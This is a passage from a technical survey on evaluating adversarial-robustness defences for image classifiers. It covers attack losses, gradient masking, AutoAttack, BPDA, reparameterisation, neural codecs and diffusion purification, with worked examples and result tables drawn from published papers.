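The derivatives of these networks are accurate, so a better loss can still make the attack work. The same change even helps SPSA, which uses no derivatives and instead estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. SPSA fooled the Adversarial Interpolation network on 24.8% of images with its usual loss and on 40.3% with the decomposed loss.

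### Faults behind the logits

No loss computed from the logits can fix a fault that arises earlier in the model. By the chain rule, the loss only sets the weight on each logit's gradient. Cross-entropy spreads the weight over all the classes, the CW loss uses two, and DLR uses three. If the logits' gradients are zero, wrong or noisy, reweighting them does not help. Multiplying the loss by a large constant can sometimes keep a product from underflowing, but it cannot change a derivative that is exactly zero.

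The k-winners-take-all defence, by Xiao and colleagues (2020), deliberately builds this fault into the network. Each layer keeps its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive, so the logits jump. Along a line through image space, the margin is nearly flat in stretches, with sudden jumps between them. The gradient gives the slope of the current stretch but misses the jumps, which matter far more.

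*On Adaptive Attacks* broke this defence while keeping the ordinary cross-entropy loss. At each step, its attack averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which smooths out the jumps. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16% on an adversarially trained network for which Xiao and colleagues had claimed 50.0%. The attack takes a lot of computation, two million gradients per image. Attacks on defences that use preprocessors or random steps need similar gradient repairs. BPDA substitutes a smooth function for the preprocessor on the backward pass, and EOT averages the gradient over the defence's randomness.

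### AutoAttack

An evaluator often does not know in advance where the fault lies. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built for this situation, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, for 100 steps
- Auto-PGD on a targeted version of DLR, once for each of nine target classes
- FAB, which looks for the closest point on the decision boundary, also with nine targets
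- Square Attack, which tries random changes and keeps those that improve its score, with up to 5,000 queries

Auto-PGD starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it continues from the best point so far. The targeted DLR loss is the target's logit minus the true class's, divided by the gap between the largest logit and the average of the third- and fourth-largest. Using this average keeps the loss from being constant when the target is the third-ranked class. Because the loss uses the fourth-largest logit, the standard version of AutoAttack needs at least four classes.

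The results below, all for CIFAR-10 with a limit of about 8/255, show why Croce and Hein combined such different attacks.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
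| k-winners-take-all | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

Every attack that avoids cross-entropy got past the saturated softmax in the network of Atzmon and colleagues. But on the k-winners-take-all network, Square Attack beat all three gradient-based attacks, and FAB did not fool the network on a single image. Square Attack needs no derivatives, so it works despite the jumps in the network's output. It was also the best of the four attacks on nearly all the MNIST networks. On the one by Mądry and colleagues, it reduced accuracy to 88.56% with at most 5,000 queries per image. The tuned PGD of Gowal and colleagues reduced it to 88.21%, using up to 1.8 million gradient computations per image.

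Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks that do not use randomness. It found lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one, and more than 10 points lower for 13 of them. They recommend it as a minimum test. *On Adaptive Attacks* goes further and argues that the evaluation of a new defence cannot be automated. The k-winners-take-all results support this. AutoAttack left the network with 18.50% accuracy, while the attack built for the defence left a similar network with almost none.

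AutoAttack was still a standard test in 2026, though not a universal one. RobustBench uses it to rank models, Bunzel's July 2026 review relied on those rankings, and Pan used it to check a new training method. Durgule's 2026 evaluation used PGD instead. Mahmood and colleagues, whose ballot networks have only two classes, relied mainly on Auto-PGD, which they called state of the art in 2025.

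## Evidence from networks trained with a loss other than cross-entropy

Some networks are trained to map each image close to a fixed point in output space that represents its class, rather than to output log-probabilities. The network predicts the class whose point is nearest to its output. Training does minimise a loss, usually a squared distance, but an evaluator may still attack the network through softmax and cross-entropy. Researchers have reported high robustness for several defences of this kind, but stronger attacks later removed nearly all of it from two of them.

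### When the class scores are distances

Write $\phi$ for the network's output on an image and $\mu_i$ for the point that belongs to class $i$. A cross-entropy attack needs logits, and $z_i = -\|\phi - \mu_i\|^2$ is a natural choice because the largest logit then belongs to the nearest point. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the output is

$$\nabla_\phi L = 2\sum_{j \ne y} p_j\,(\mu_j - \mu_y).$$

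Each term points from the true class's point $\mu_y$ towards a rival's, which is a useful direction for an attack. But successful training puts $\phi$ close to $\mu_y$ and far from the rivals' points, so every rival's $p_j$ is tiny and the sum can round to zero.

An attack can instead use the training loss, by increasing $\|\phi - \mu_y\|^2$. This loss does not saturate, but it does not depend on the other classes. Its gradient with respect to $\phi$, $2(\phi - \mu_y)$, points in the direction in which the output already deviates from its target.

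For example, suppose there are three classes with points A = (10, 0), B = (−5, 8.66) and C = (−5, −8.66). An image of class A has the output (10.5, 0), and the attacker can move this output by up to 10 in any direction.

| Attack objective | Output after the attack | Distance to A | Distance to B | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise cross-entropy | (10.5, 0) | 0.5 | 17.8 | A |
| Raise squared distance from A | (20.5, 0) | 10.5 | 26.9 | A |
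| Lower squared distance to B | (1.8, 4.9) | 9.6 | 7.8 | B |
| Lower the margin of A over B | (1.8, 5.0) | 9.6 | 7.8 | B |

The cross-entropy attack never moves from its starting point, because the logits differ by 315 and the gradient rounds to zero. The attack that maximises the distance from A reaches its highest possible loss but still fails, because it also moves the output away from B and C.

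### Squared error with random codewords

In *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (2018), Saito and Roy trained three versions of DenseNet, an image network. The first was standard, with softmax outputs and cross-entropy loss. The second kept the softmax but minimised the squared error between the probabilities and the one-hot label. The third had 128 tanh outputs. Each class had a codeword of 128 random numbers between −1 and 1, and the network learned to output the codeword for the image's class. It predicted the class whose codeword was nearest to its output. All three versions had about 93% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

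Saito and Roy did adapt their attacks. The attacker knew the codewords, and the gradient attacks used squared error against the two networks trained with that loss. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, or about 25 levels out of 255. The basic iterative method is PGD without the random start.

| Attack | Cross-entropy | Squared error, softmax | Squared error, codewords |
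|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 19.3% | 66.6% | 60.4% |
| Basic iterative method, 10 steps of 0.05 | 4.2% | 24.0% | 39.0% |
| PGD, 40 steps of 0.01 | 4.1% | 60.8% | 83.9% |

The codeword network's true robust accuracy is at most 39.0%, the lowest figure in its column, even though the PGD row appears to show an enormous gain. One FGSM step also lowered this network's accuracy more than 40 PGD steps did, which is suspicious. At half the perturbation limit, the lowest accuracy under any of the gradient attacks was 63.4%. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues kept only 45.8% accuracy at a smaller limit, so a network trained without adversarial examples is unlikely to be that robust.

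The untargeted attacks increased the distance from the true codeword, an objective with the weakness shown in the three-class example. The tanh is less likely to be the cause, because the codeword entries are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the average slope of a tanh over those output values is two thirds.

For the network with softmax outputs, the squared-error training loss can be an even worse attack objective than cross-entropy. With two classes and a wrong-class probability of $e$, the gradient with respect to the logits has entries of size $e$ for cross-entropy and about $4e^2$ for squared error. At a logit margin of 20, these sizes are $2 \times 10^{-9}$ and $2 \times 10^{-17}$. The squared-error gradient underflows at about half the margin at which the cross-entropy gradient does.

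The largest accuracy gains that Saito and Roy reported, up to 98.7 percentage points, were measured against the unmodified Carlini-Wagner attack. That attack treats each output as the score of one class, which makes no sense for a network with 128 outputs and ten classes, so they also wrote a version that compares distances to codewords. The table shows how often each version made the codeword network predict a randomly chosen target class.

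| Dataset | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.6% | 77.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.2% | 86.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 59.2% | 82.9% |

Both versions succeeded every time on the ordinary network, and Saito and Roy took the remaining difference as a sign of robustness. But with no perturbation limit, this attack could in principle turn any image into a correctly classified image of the target class, so a success rate below 100% means the search failed. Saito and Roy ran 5 rounds of 1,000 steps, far fewer than Carlini and Wagner used. The distance to the adversarial examples would have been a better measure of robustness.

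Without relying on an attack, Saito and Roy also calculated an upper bound on how much each convolutional layer could amplify a change in its input. The bounds were up to three times smaller in the softmax network trained on squared error than in the ordinary one. However, dividing all the logits by three would also make a network three times less sensitive, without moving the decision boundary. A smaller bound implies robustness only if the margins have not shrunk along with it. The codeword network may have been somewhat more robust than the ordinary one, but these experiments cannot show by how much.

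### Fixed class centres

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, argued that cross-entropy spreads a network's features too thinly. A feature vector can keep lowering the loss by moving further from the decision boundary, so images of the same class need not end up close together. Their Max-Mahalanobis centre loss instead minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\phi - \mu_y\|^2,$$

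with centres that stay fixed during training and lie as far apart as possible on a sphere. They expected the resulting dense clusters to provide enough nearby examples for robust learning.

On CIFAR-10, the network kept 24.8% accuracy under 50 steps of untargeted PGD at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, compared with 3.6% for a network trained with cross-entropy. Accuracy on clean images was almost the same, at 92.7% and 92.9%.

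Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry re-evaluated this defence in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They found that the largest logit was usually near 0 and the rest near −200, which saturates the softmax. The gap is this large because the ten centres lie on a sphere of radius 10, and the squared distance between any two is 222. An output at its own centre therefore has one logit of 0 and nine of −222.

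The pattern reminded the evaluators of defensive distillation, so they first divided the logits by a large constant. This lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%. They then dropped the softmax and minimised $\|\phi - \mu_i\|^2$ for each wrong class $i$ in turn. Accuracy fell below 0.5% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$.

The evaluators therefore attacked the distances directly. They left trying the Carlini-Wagner loss as an exercise for the reader, but it would probably have worked too. When all centres have the same length, the target's logit minus the true class's equals $2\phi\cdot(\mu_t - \mu_y)$, so its gradient with respect to $\phi$ always points along $\mu_t - \mu_y$. Descending the squared distance to the target moves the output along $\mu_t - \phi$, which is the same direction when the output is at the true class's centre.

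The two papers disagree about the original evaluation. According to *On Adaptive Attacks*, it used cross-entropy and included no adaptive attack. Pang and colleagues write that they attacked with their own training loss, raising the distance from the true class's centre in untargeted attacks and lowering the distance to the target class's centre in targeted ones. Their targeted attack left 26.6% accuracy. If their account is right, that attack already had the same objective as the re-evaluation, which improved on it mainly by trying all nine wrong classes and counting a success on any of them.

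Other results do not establish which loss produced the 24.8%. A network from the same group kept 90.2% accuracy under Croce and Hein's cross-entropy attack, which suggests that the loss was not cross-entropy. But dividing the logits by a constant helped the evaluators, so the attack they started from probably used a softmax.

Pang and colleagues checked for gradient masking with SPSA. As they increased the number of samples per gradient estimate from 128 to 8,192, accuracy under ten steps of SPSA fell from 57.0% to 37.0%, close to the 36.0% under ten steps of PGD. They took this similarity as evidence of real robustness. It suggests that the derivatives were accurate, but if both attacks use the same unsuitable loss, they can both overestimate robustness.

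### Error-correcting codes

*Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness* (Verma and Swami, 2019) represents each class with a codeword from coding theory. Engineers choose codewords that differ in many bits so that a receiver can recognise a message even if noise flips a few. Any two one-hot labels differ in only two positions. Verma and Swami used Hadamard codes, in which any two codewords differ in exactly half of their bits, and split the bits among four separate networks so that one perturbation would be less likely to flip many bits at once.

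The defence passes each network's raw scores through a tanh to get a vector $s$. It gives class $k$ a probability proportional to $\max(s \cdot C_k, 0)$, where $C_k$ is the class's codeword, with bits written as $-1$ and $1$. On CIFAR-10, the version with 32 bits had 57.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 47.0% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The ensemble had no adversarial training and was also more accurate on clean images, with 89.1% compared with 87.1%.

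Verma and Swami gave two reasons to think the robustness was genuine. The defence used only standard components, and its accuracy fell towards zero as the perturbation limit grew. In the re-evaluation, the same curve was evidence against genuine robustness, because accuracy was still nearly 40% at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. At that limit an attacker can turn every image the same uniform grey. The classifier gives them all the same answer, so its true robust accuracy cannot exceed the share of the most common class, which is about 11% on MNIST.

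The evaluators found the likely cause in the code, which squashed the raw scores, took a logarithm, applied a softmax, and then took another logarithm to compute cross-entropy. The first logarithm and the softmax cancel in exact arithmetic, because a softmax of log-probabilities returns the original probabilities, but on a computer they can introduce rounding errors.

The worst case occurs when the network's output exactly matches the correct class's codeword. Hadamard codewords are orthogonal, so every other class then gets a probability of exactly zero, whose logarithm is minus infinity. The tanh also causes trouble because 32-bit arithmetic rounds its value to 1 for raw scores above about 9, so software that computes the slope as $1 - \tanh^2$ gets zero.

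For their attack, the evaluators removed the squashing function and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss. Accuracy fell below 20% at $\varepsilon = 0.031$. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes, ran every attack from five random starts, and accepted an adversarial example from any step of the search. This brought accuracy below 5%.

The logit-margin objective was part of the remedy, but it could not have restored the gradient lost where the tanh is flat, so the attack also had to bypass the tanh, which lies between the networks' raw scores and the class scores. The evaluators did not measure the two changes separately, so we cannot tell how much each contributed. Removing the tanh also changes the function slightly, because a single very large raw score can then outweigh several others. An attacker can still use the modified model to find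 a perturbation, provided that the intact defence also misclassifies the perturbed input.

### Training loss against cross-entropy

Petersen, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification via Stable Distribution Propagation*, compared the two kinds of attack loss directly. Their method estimates how random noise in the input would spread through a network to its outputs. During training, it compares the true class with each wrong class, computes the probability that the true class scores higher, and averages the resulting losses. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel, this probability is

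$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \mathrm{erf}\left(\frac{z_y - z_i}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\|\nabla_x (z_y - z_i)\|_2}\right)\right),$$

where erf is a smooth S-shaped function that runs from $-1$ to $1$. As in FAB, the difference of logits divided by the length of its gradient estimates the distance to the boundary between the two classes. Like the loss of Atzmon and colleagues, this one does not control the scale of the logits, so a cross-entropy attack on the trained network may meet a saturated softmax.

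Petersen and colleagues ran PGD with both losses on their networks and found that the attack on the training loss was stronger. The training loss compares the true class with the other classes, unlike the squared distance from the true class's centre, so raising it tends to bring the image closer to a decision boundary. It can still saturate when an image is many standard deviations from every boundary. To allow for this, they counted an attack as successful whenever the gradient was zero for any pixel, even if the classifier's prediction had not changed.

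Under this strict rule, the best network kept 85% accuracy on MNIST at $\varepsilon = 16/255$, compared with 14% for a network trained with cross-entropy. The rule excludes robustness that comes from zero gradients, but nonzero gradients that point in a poor direction could still inflate the measured accuracy.

### Attack what decides the class

These cases suggest that an attack should target the quantity that decides the class. For a network that picks the nearest centre or codeword, this is the distance to the true class's point compared with the distance to a rival's. For an ordinary network, it is the margin. As Croce and Hein note, if an adversarial example exists, the highest value of the Carlini-Wagner loss within the permitted box is positive, so a perfect search would find one. *On Adaptive Attacks* calls a loss consistent if higher values always mean a stronger attack, and treats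 an inconsistent loss as a deeper problem than one that is merely hard to optimise.

Attacking the training loss is less reliable. It worked for Petersen and colleagues, whose loss depends on differences between classes, but increasing the squared distance from the true centre can leave the prediction unchanged even with a perfect search. The error-correcting codes show that a consistent loss doesn't guarantee success either, because the gradient must still propagate back to the pixels and the attacker may need to try every wrong class.

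Some robustness survives suitable attacks, most clearly when the defence includes adversarial training. Pang and colleagues combined their loss with untargeted adversarial training and reported 55.0% accuracy under 50 steps of PGD, compared with 53.9% for adversarial training with cross-entropy. Most of that robustness presumably comes from the adversarial training. With targeted adversarial training and a perturbation limit of 16/255, the gap was much larger (45.1% against 16.0%). But by their own account they attacked the two networks with different losses, and the untargeted loss used on their own network was the less reliable one, so part of the gap may be an artefact.

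More recently, Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, used learned class centres as the classifier's final weights but still trained mainly with cross-entropy, on clean and attacked images. They added terms that pull features towards their own centre and push the centres apart. They report competitive robustness and better accuracy on clean images than other adversarial training methods. Because their network learns its scores under a softmax, a cross-entropy attack is better suited to it than to a network trained only on distances.

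Error-correcting codes may also still have some value. *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) found that code-based ensembles resisted adaptive attacks better when their member networks were independent and their codewords well separated. However, Verma and Swami had already used separate networks and widely spaced codewords, and their defence's accuracy still fell below 5%.

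The network of Petersen and colleagues has the strongest evidence of real robustness among those without adversarial training, although they acknowledge that adversarial training does better. Its 85% accuracy under attack was measured with a perturbation limit about a fifth of the 0.3 commonly used on MNIST, and they attacked it with two losses that both combine all the wrong classes. Attacking each wrong class separately, with several random starts, might lower the figure considerably, as it did for the error-correcting codes.

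## Evidence from input-transformation defences

Input-transformation defences can disrupt the gradient in the preprocessor $g$ of a classifier $f(g(x))$, whereas a saturated softmax disrupts it at the output. Cropping only selects pixels and rescaling is linear, so, as Mucsányi and colleagues point out, an attacker can differentiate through both. Other preprocessors round values or search for a replacement image, and these operations have no useful derivative.

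### Backward pass differentiable approximation

Of the three factors in the input gradient, $J_g(x)^\top J_f(u)^\top \nabla_z L$ with $u = g(x)$, the attacker can compute the last two by running the preprocessor, feeding its output to the network and differentiating the network as usual. Only $J_g$ is missing. But a preprocessor that cleans an image without spoiling it must return something close to the original, so $g(x) \approx x$. The derivative of the identity function is the identity matrix. Putting that in place of $J_g$ gives

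$$\nabla_x L \approx J_f(u)^\top \, \nabla_z L, \qquad u = g(x).$$

The attacker computes the network's gradient at the cleaned image and applies it to the uncleaned one. This simplest case of BPDA is also called the straight-through estimator. Implementing it takes one line of code, which makes the preprocessor's backward function return the incoming gradient unchanged.

A rounding function has slope 0 between its jumps, but its average slope is 1 because its output rises as fast as its input over many jumps. An attack that takes many steps depends on this average slope, so it can replace the derivative of 0 with 1.

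The identity does not always fit, for example when $g$ turns one number into a list of numbers. The general form of BPDA uses any differentiable function $\tilde g$ that approximates $g$:

$$\nabla_x L \approx J_{\tilde g}(x)^\top \, J_f(g(x))^\top \, \nabla_z L.$$

The same substitution works for a layer inside the network. Athalye and colleagues note that BPDA often needs more steps than an ordinary attack, because each gradient is slightly wrong.

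The formula still contains $g(x)$ because the real preprocessor runs on the forward pass. If the attacker used $\tilde g$ there too, the network's derivatives would be computed at the wrong input, and the attack could stop at an image that fools only the classifier with the approximation. When Athalye and colleagues used the approximation on both passes, the attack was completely ineffective against one defence, PixelDefend, and many times less effective against another, thermometer encoding.

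### Bit-depth reduction by hand

Bit-depth reduction stores each pixel value with fewer bits. Two bits allow four levels: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Two-bit reduction changes the image $(0.58, 0.45, 0.30, 0.60)$ to $(2/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3)$. The four-pixel model, whose margin is $3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - x_4$, receives the reduced image and outputs A with a margin of 1.

The derivative of the rounding is zero, so PGD does not change the input under cross-entropy or the CW loss. With BPDA and the CW loss, the gradient is $(3, -2, 1, -1)$. Signed descent with steps of 0.03 and a perturbation limit of 0.1 then goes as follows.

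| Step | Image | What the network receives | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.58, 0.45, 0.30, 0.60) | (2/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.55, 0.48, 0.27, 0.63) | (2/3, 1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | 1 |
| 2 | (0.52, 0.51, 0.24, 0.66) | (2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 2/3) | 1/3 |
| 3 | (0.49, 0.54, 0.21, 0.69) | (1/3, 2/3, 1/3, 2/3) | −2/3 |

The first step does not change the transformed input that the network receives, but it moves two pixels closer to a jump in the transformation. By the third step, both pixels have crossed a jump, and the classifier outputs B. Cross-entropy would give the same gradient signs and therefore the same three steps.

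The image $(0.51, 0.64, 0.29, 0.61)$ shows why BPDA must keep the rounding on the forward pass. Without rounding, the image's margin is $-0.07$, so an attack that used the identity on both the forward and backward passes would stop there and count the image as a success. But the defended classifier rounds the image to $(2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 2/3)$ and still classifies it as A, with a margin of $1/3$. BPDA uses the rounded scores, so it takes one more step of $0.03$ and reaches a margin of $-2/3$.

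### Image transformations and thermometer encoding

Guo and colleagues (2018) proposed five transformations for ImageNet classifiers. Three were familiar: cropping and rescaling, bit-depth reduction, and JPEG compression. The fourth dropped random pixels and filled them in by total variation minimisation, which favours smooth images. The fifth, image quilting, rebuilt the picture from small patches of clean images. The best transformation kept over 60% accuracy under the strongest attack Guo and colleagues tried. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce their results for FGSM, DeepFool (which steps towards the nearest estimated decision boundary) and the Carlini-Wagner attack. All three attacks did poorly against the transformations.

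Athalye and colleagues chose their attack on each transformation according to how it obstructed gradients. Cropping and rescaling needed only EOT, which averages over the random crops. For bit-depth reduction and JPEG, they used BPDA with the identity function. They combined the two methods for total variation minimisation and quilting, which are both random and non-differentiable. Accuracy on the strongest defence fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation limit in Guo and colleagues' original paper. The attack also made the model predict a randomly chosen target class every time, which is harder than causing any error. Guo and colleagues had credited their defence's strength partly to randomness that the attacker could not see, and quilting may be stronger against an attacker who does not know exactly how it works.

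Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues (2018), replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones that fills up like a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. They wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples. Gradient steps cannot be taken on a row of bits, so they designed an attack for such inputs, called LS-PGA. Under this attack on CIFAR-10, with pixel changes limited to 0.031, a network with the encoding alone was 50% accurate, and one also adversarially trained against LS-PGA was 80% accurate.

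Adversarial examples transferred from a different, adversarially trained network had already given a reason to doubt the 80% figure. They reduced accuracy to 67%, so an attack that never used the defended network's gradients was more effective than the white-box attack.

The identity does not fit this encoding, so Athalye and colleagues used a ramp for each entry $k$ of the $l$ levels:

$$\tilde g_k(x) = \min(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1).$$

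Rounding the ramp up gives the real encoding. (Athalye and colleagues print "floor", which would give zero for every entry.) For a pixel value of 0.66, the ramp has slope 1 for the first six entries and slope 0 for the rest, so the attack adds up the network's derivatives for those six. This crude approximation leaves out the seventh entry, which would change next if the pixel got brighter.

Under the attack, accuracy without adversarial training fell to 1% at a perturbation limit of 0.015 and to 0% at 0.031. With adversarial training it fell from 80% to 30%, well below the 47% that the network of Mądry and colleagues kept without any encoding. Athalye and colleagues attribute the difference to LS-PGA, the attack used in training, which was too weak to make the network resistant to a stronger one.

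### PixelDefend, Defense-GAN and reparameterisation

Two other defences from 2018 replace the input with a similar image that a generative model considers likely. The idea behind both is that adversarial examples lie away from natural images, so moving the input back towards natural images should undo the attack.

PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues (2018), uses a model that assigns each pixel value a probability given the pixels before it. It goes through the image greedily, choosing probable values within a small distance of the originals. Song and colleagues reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations of up to 0.031. They dismissed an attack through the whole procedure as requiring too much computation, and expected its gradients to vanish. BPDA avoided both problems by treating the procedure as the identity function on the backward pass, and it cut accuracy to 9%. Adding PixelDefend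 to an adversarially trained network gave no more robustness than the adversarial training alone.

Defense-GAN, by Samangouei and colleagues (2018), uses a generator $G$, a network that turns a short code $z$ into an image of a handwritten digit. To classify an image $x$, it searches by gradient descent for the code whose image is closest to $x$, then classifies the generated image. An attacker who differentiates through the search must multiply the derivatives of all its steps, and the product can vanish or explode.

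Reparameterisation avoids this product. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the preprocessor leaves alone, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. Searching over $z$ instead of $x$ removes $g$ from the gradient:

$$\nabla_z L = J_h(z)^\top \, J_f(h(z))^\top \, \nabla_{\text{logits}} L.$$

For Defense-GAN, $h$ is the generator itself, since the closest generated image to a generated image should be that same image. The attack minimises

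$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z)),$$

where $\ell$ penalises correct classification. It starts from the code that best reproduces $x$ and needs to differentiate through $G$ only once per step. Athalye and colleagues ran 50,000 steps per image, which took under a minute. The attack always found a generated image that the network misclassified, at an average distance of 0.0027 from the original, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier.

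These images would defeat Defense-GAN if its search were perfect, but the actual search returns a slightly different image from the one it receives, and the difference is enough to undo the attack. Athalye and colleagues then used BPDA with the identity, which succeeded only 45% of the time. The remaining 55% accuracy is an upper bound on Defense-GAN's robustness. Some of that robustness may be real, but the defence's principle gives little reason to expect it, since adversarial examples exist among the generator's own images.

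### The part played by the loss

Athalye and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner formulation for attacks limited by Euclidean distance, such as those on Guo and colleagues' transformations and Defense-GAN. These attacks minimised a distance plus a weighted penalty. For attacks limited by the largest pixel change, such as those on thermometer encoding and PixelDefend, they used PGD. They considered the choice of optimiser far less important than taking many steps. The objective defined what to minimise, and BPDA or reparameterisation supplied a usable gradient for doing so.

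The same formulation had already failed without that repair. The Carlini-Wagner attack was among those that did poorly against the transformations of Guo and colleagues. Samangouei and colleagues had also run it against Defense-GAN, differentiating through the defence's search and setting no limit on the perturbation. It caused errors on at most 30% of images for their weakest model and under 5% for their strongest. Because the perturbation was unlimited, these failures mean that the attack's own search went wrong, even though its loss used the logits.

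*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) provides a more controlled comparison. It preprocesses images with codecs, which compress each image and reconstruct it before classification. All the codecs in the table except JPEG are neural networks. The figures are accuracies of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Codec | No attack | True gradient | Identity stand-in | Learned stand-in | New objective |
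|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% | 78.82% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% | 68.67% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% | 59.20% |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% | 55.67% |

The attacks with the true gradient and the identity stand-in both take ten steps on cross-entropy and differ mainly in the backward pass. On Hyperprior, replacing the true gradient with the identity reduced accuracy from 78.84% to 10.94%. When Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random noise, a 400-step attack did about as well as it had with the true gradient. The learned stand-in, a U-Net (an image-to-image network) trained to imitate the codec, did even better than the identity, but it had 100 steps rather than ten.

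The last column changes the objective instead. This attack maximises the difference between the codec's input and output. It had no effect on Hyperprior even with 20 steps, as expected from the chain rule. But this is not a clean test of the loss, because the objective ignores the classifier and would be a poor choice anyway. On JPEG, for which Räber and colleagues used a differentiable version, accuracy was 8.72% under the cross-entropy attack and 68.67% under this one.

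None of these evaluations replaced cross-entropy with the CW loss while keeping everything else fixed. The experiment is unnecessary for a preprocessor whose derivative is exactly zero, because both losses then give a zero gradient. If the derivative is only noisy, the CW loss could help a little when the softmax is also saturated.

### Realistic reconstructions

BPDA made the attack much weaker on HiFiC and CRDR, the two codecs in the last rows of the table. On HiFiC, accuracy under attack was 44.65% with the identity approximation and 11.83% with the true gradient. Both codecs generate plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, so their output differs from their input in ways that the identity does not capture. BPDA therefore discarded useful information from a derivative that was available.

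Räber and colleagues describe this quality as realism, meaning how closely a codec's reconstructions, as a group, resemble natural images. Distortion measures how far each reconstruction is from its original. CRDR has a setting that trades one for the other, so the researchers could vary realism within a single codec. The table shows accuracy against PGD at 4/255 as the number of steps increases.

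| PGD steps | CRDR, low realism | CRDR, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

Part of the gap exists before any attack, because the low-realism setting produces artefacts that confuse the classifier. But the high-realism setting also keeps a larger share of its clean accuracy after 400 steps, 31% compared with 17%.

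Räber and colleagues argue that masking does not explain this advantage. True gradients worked better than either stand-in at 4/255, and raising the perturbation limit to 16/255 reduced accuracy to 1.30%, whereas accuracy with Hyperprior stayed at 77.84%. They also found that the loss surface around attacked images was about six times as rough with CRDR as without a codec, so some masking is likely, but it was slightly smoother at high realism than at low.

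At 16/255, with 100 steps each, the true-gradient attack left 2.54% accuracy on high-realism CRDR and the attack using the learned stand-in left 7.98%. They had compared the stand-in result with a true-gradient attack of only ten steps, which left 13.93%, and read the difference as a sign of more masking at large perturbations.

There is therefore fairly good evidence that realism helps for reasons other than masking, but the benefit is modest. Eleven adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers kept 58% to 71% accuracy at 4/255, and adding CRDR in front of them lowered each one's accuracy by 4 to 6 points. It is less clear why realism helps. Räber and colleagues suggest that realistic output avoids artefacts the classifier never saw in training, and that the invented detail covers up the attacker's changes.

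Repeated JPEG compression had also seemed to help, but the effect was mostly gradient masking. With 50 rounds of compression and a perturbation limit of 8/255, an attack that differentiated through all 50 rounds left 67.92% accuracy. An attack computed through a single round left 7.10% against the same 50-round defence. A single round produces nearly the same image as 50, so it is a good substitute and has a much shorter backward pass.

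JPEG compression alone still fails against adaptive attacks. In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) attacked it with BPDA and EOT on four ImageNet classifiers at 4/255, and accuracy was 0% on all four. Their own defence puts small, trained, differentiable filters in front of the network. As with CRDR, replacing the defence's true gradient with the identity made the attack weaker. On a ResNet, PGD left 53.78% accuracy with the filters' true gradients and 60.19% with BPDA. Guesmi and Shafique trained the filters so that their gradients would point in different directions, which hinders an attack that averages them. An outside evaluation would be especially useful because a defence can make gradients less helpful to an attacker without moving the decision boundary.

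### Purification with diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses such a model to preprocess a classifier's inputs. DiffPure adds enough noise to drown out the attacker's changes, then runs the denoising steps to recover a clean image. The classifier needs no adversarial training.

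DiffPure is differentiable, but the backward pass normally needs every intermediate result of every denoising step, and these do not fit in a graphics card's memory. The original evaluation used the adjoint method, which stores very little because it estimates the gradient by solving a second differential equation. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when AutoAttack used this gradient, as *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) recounts.

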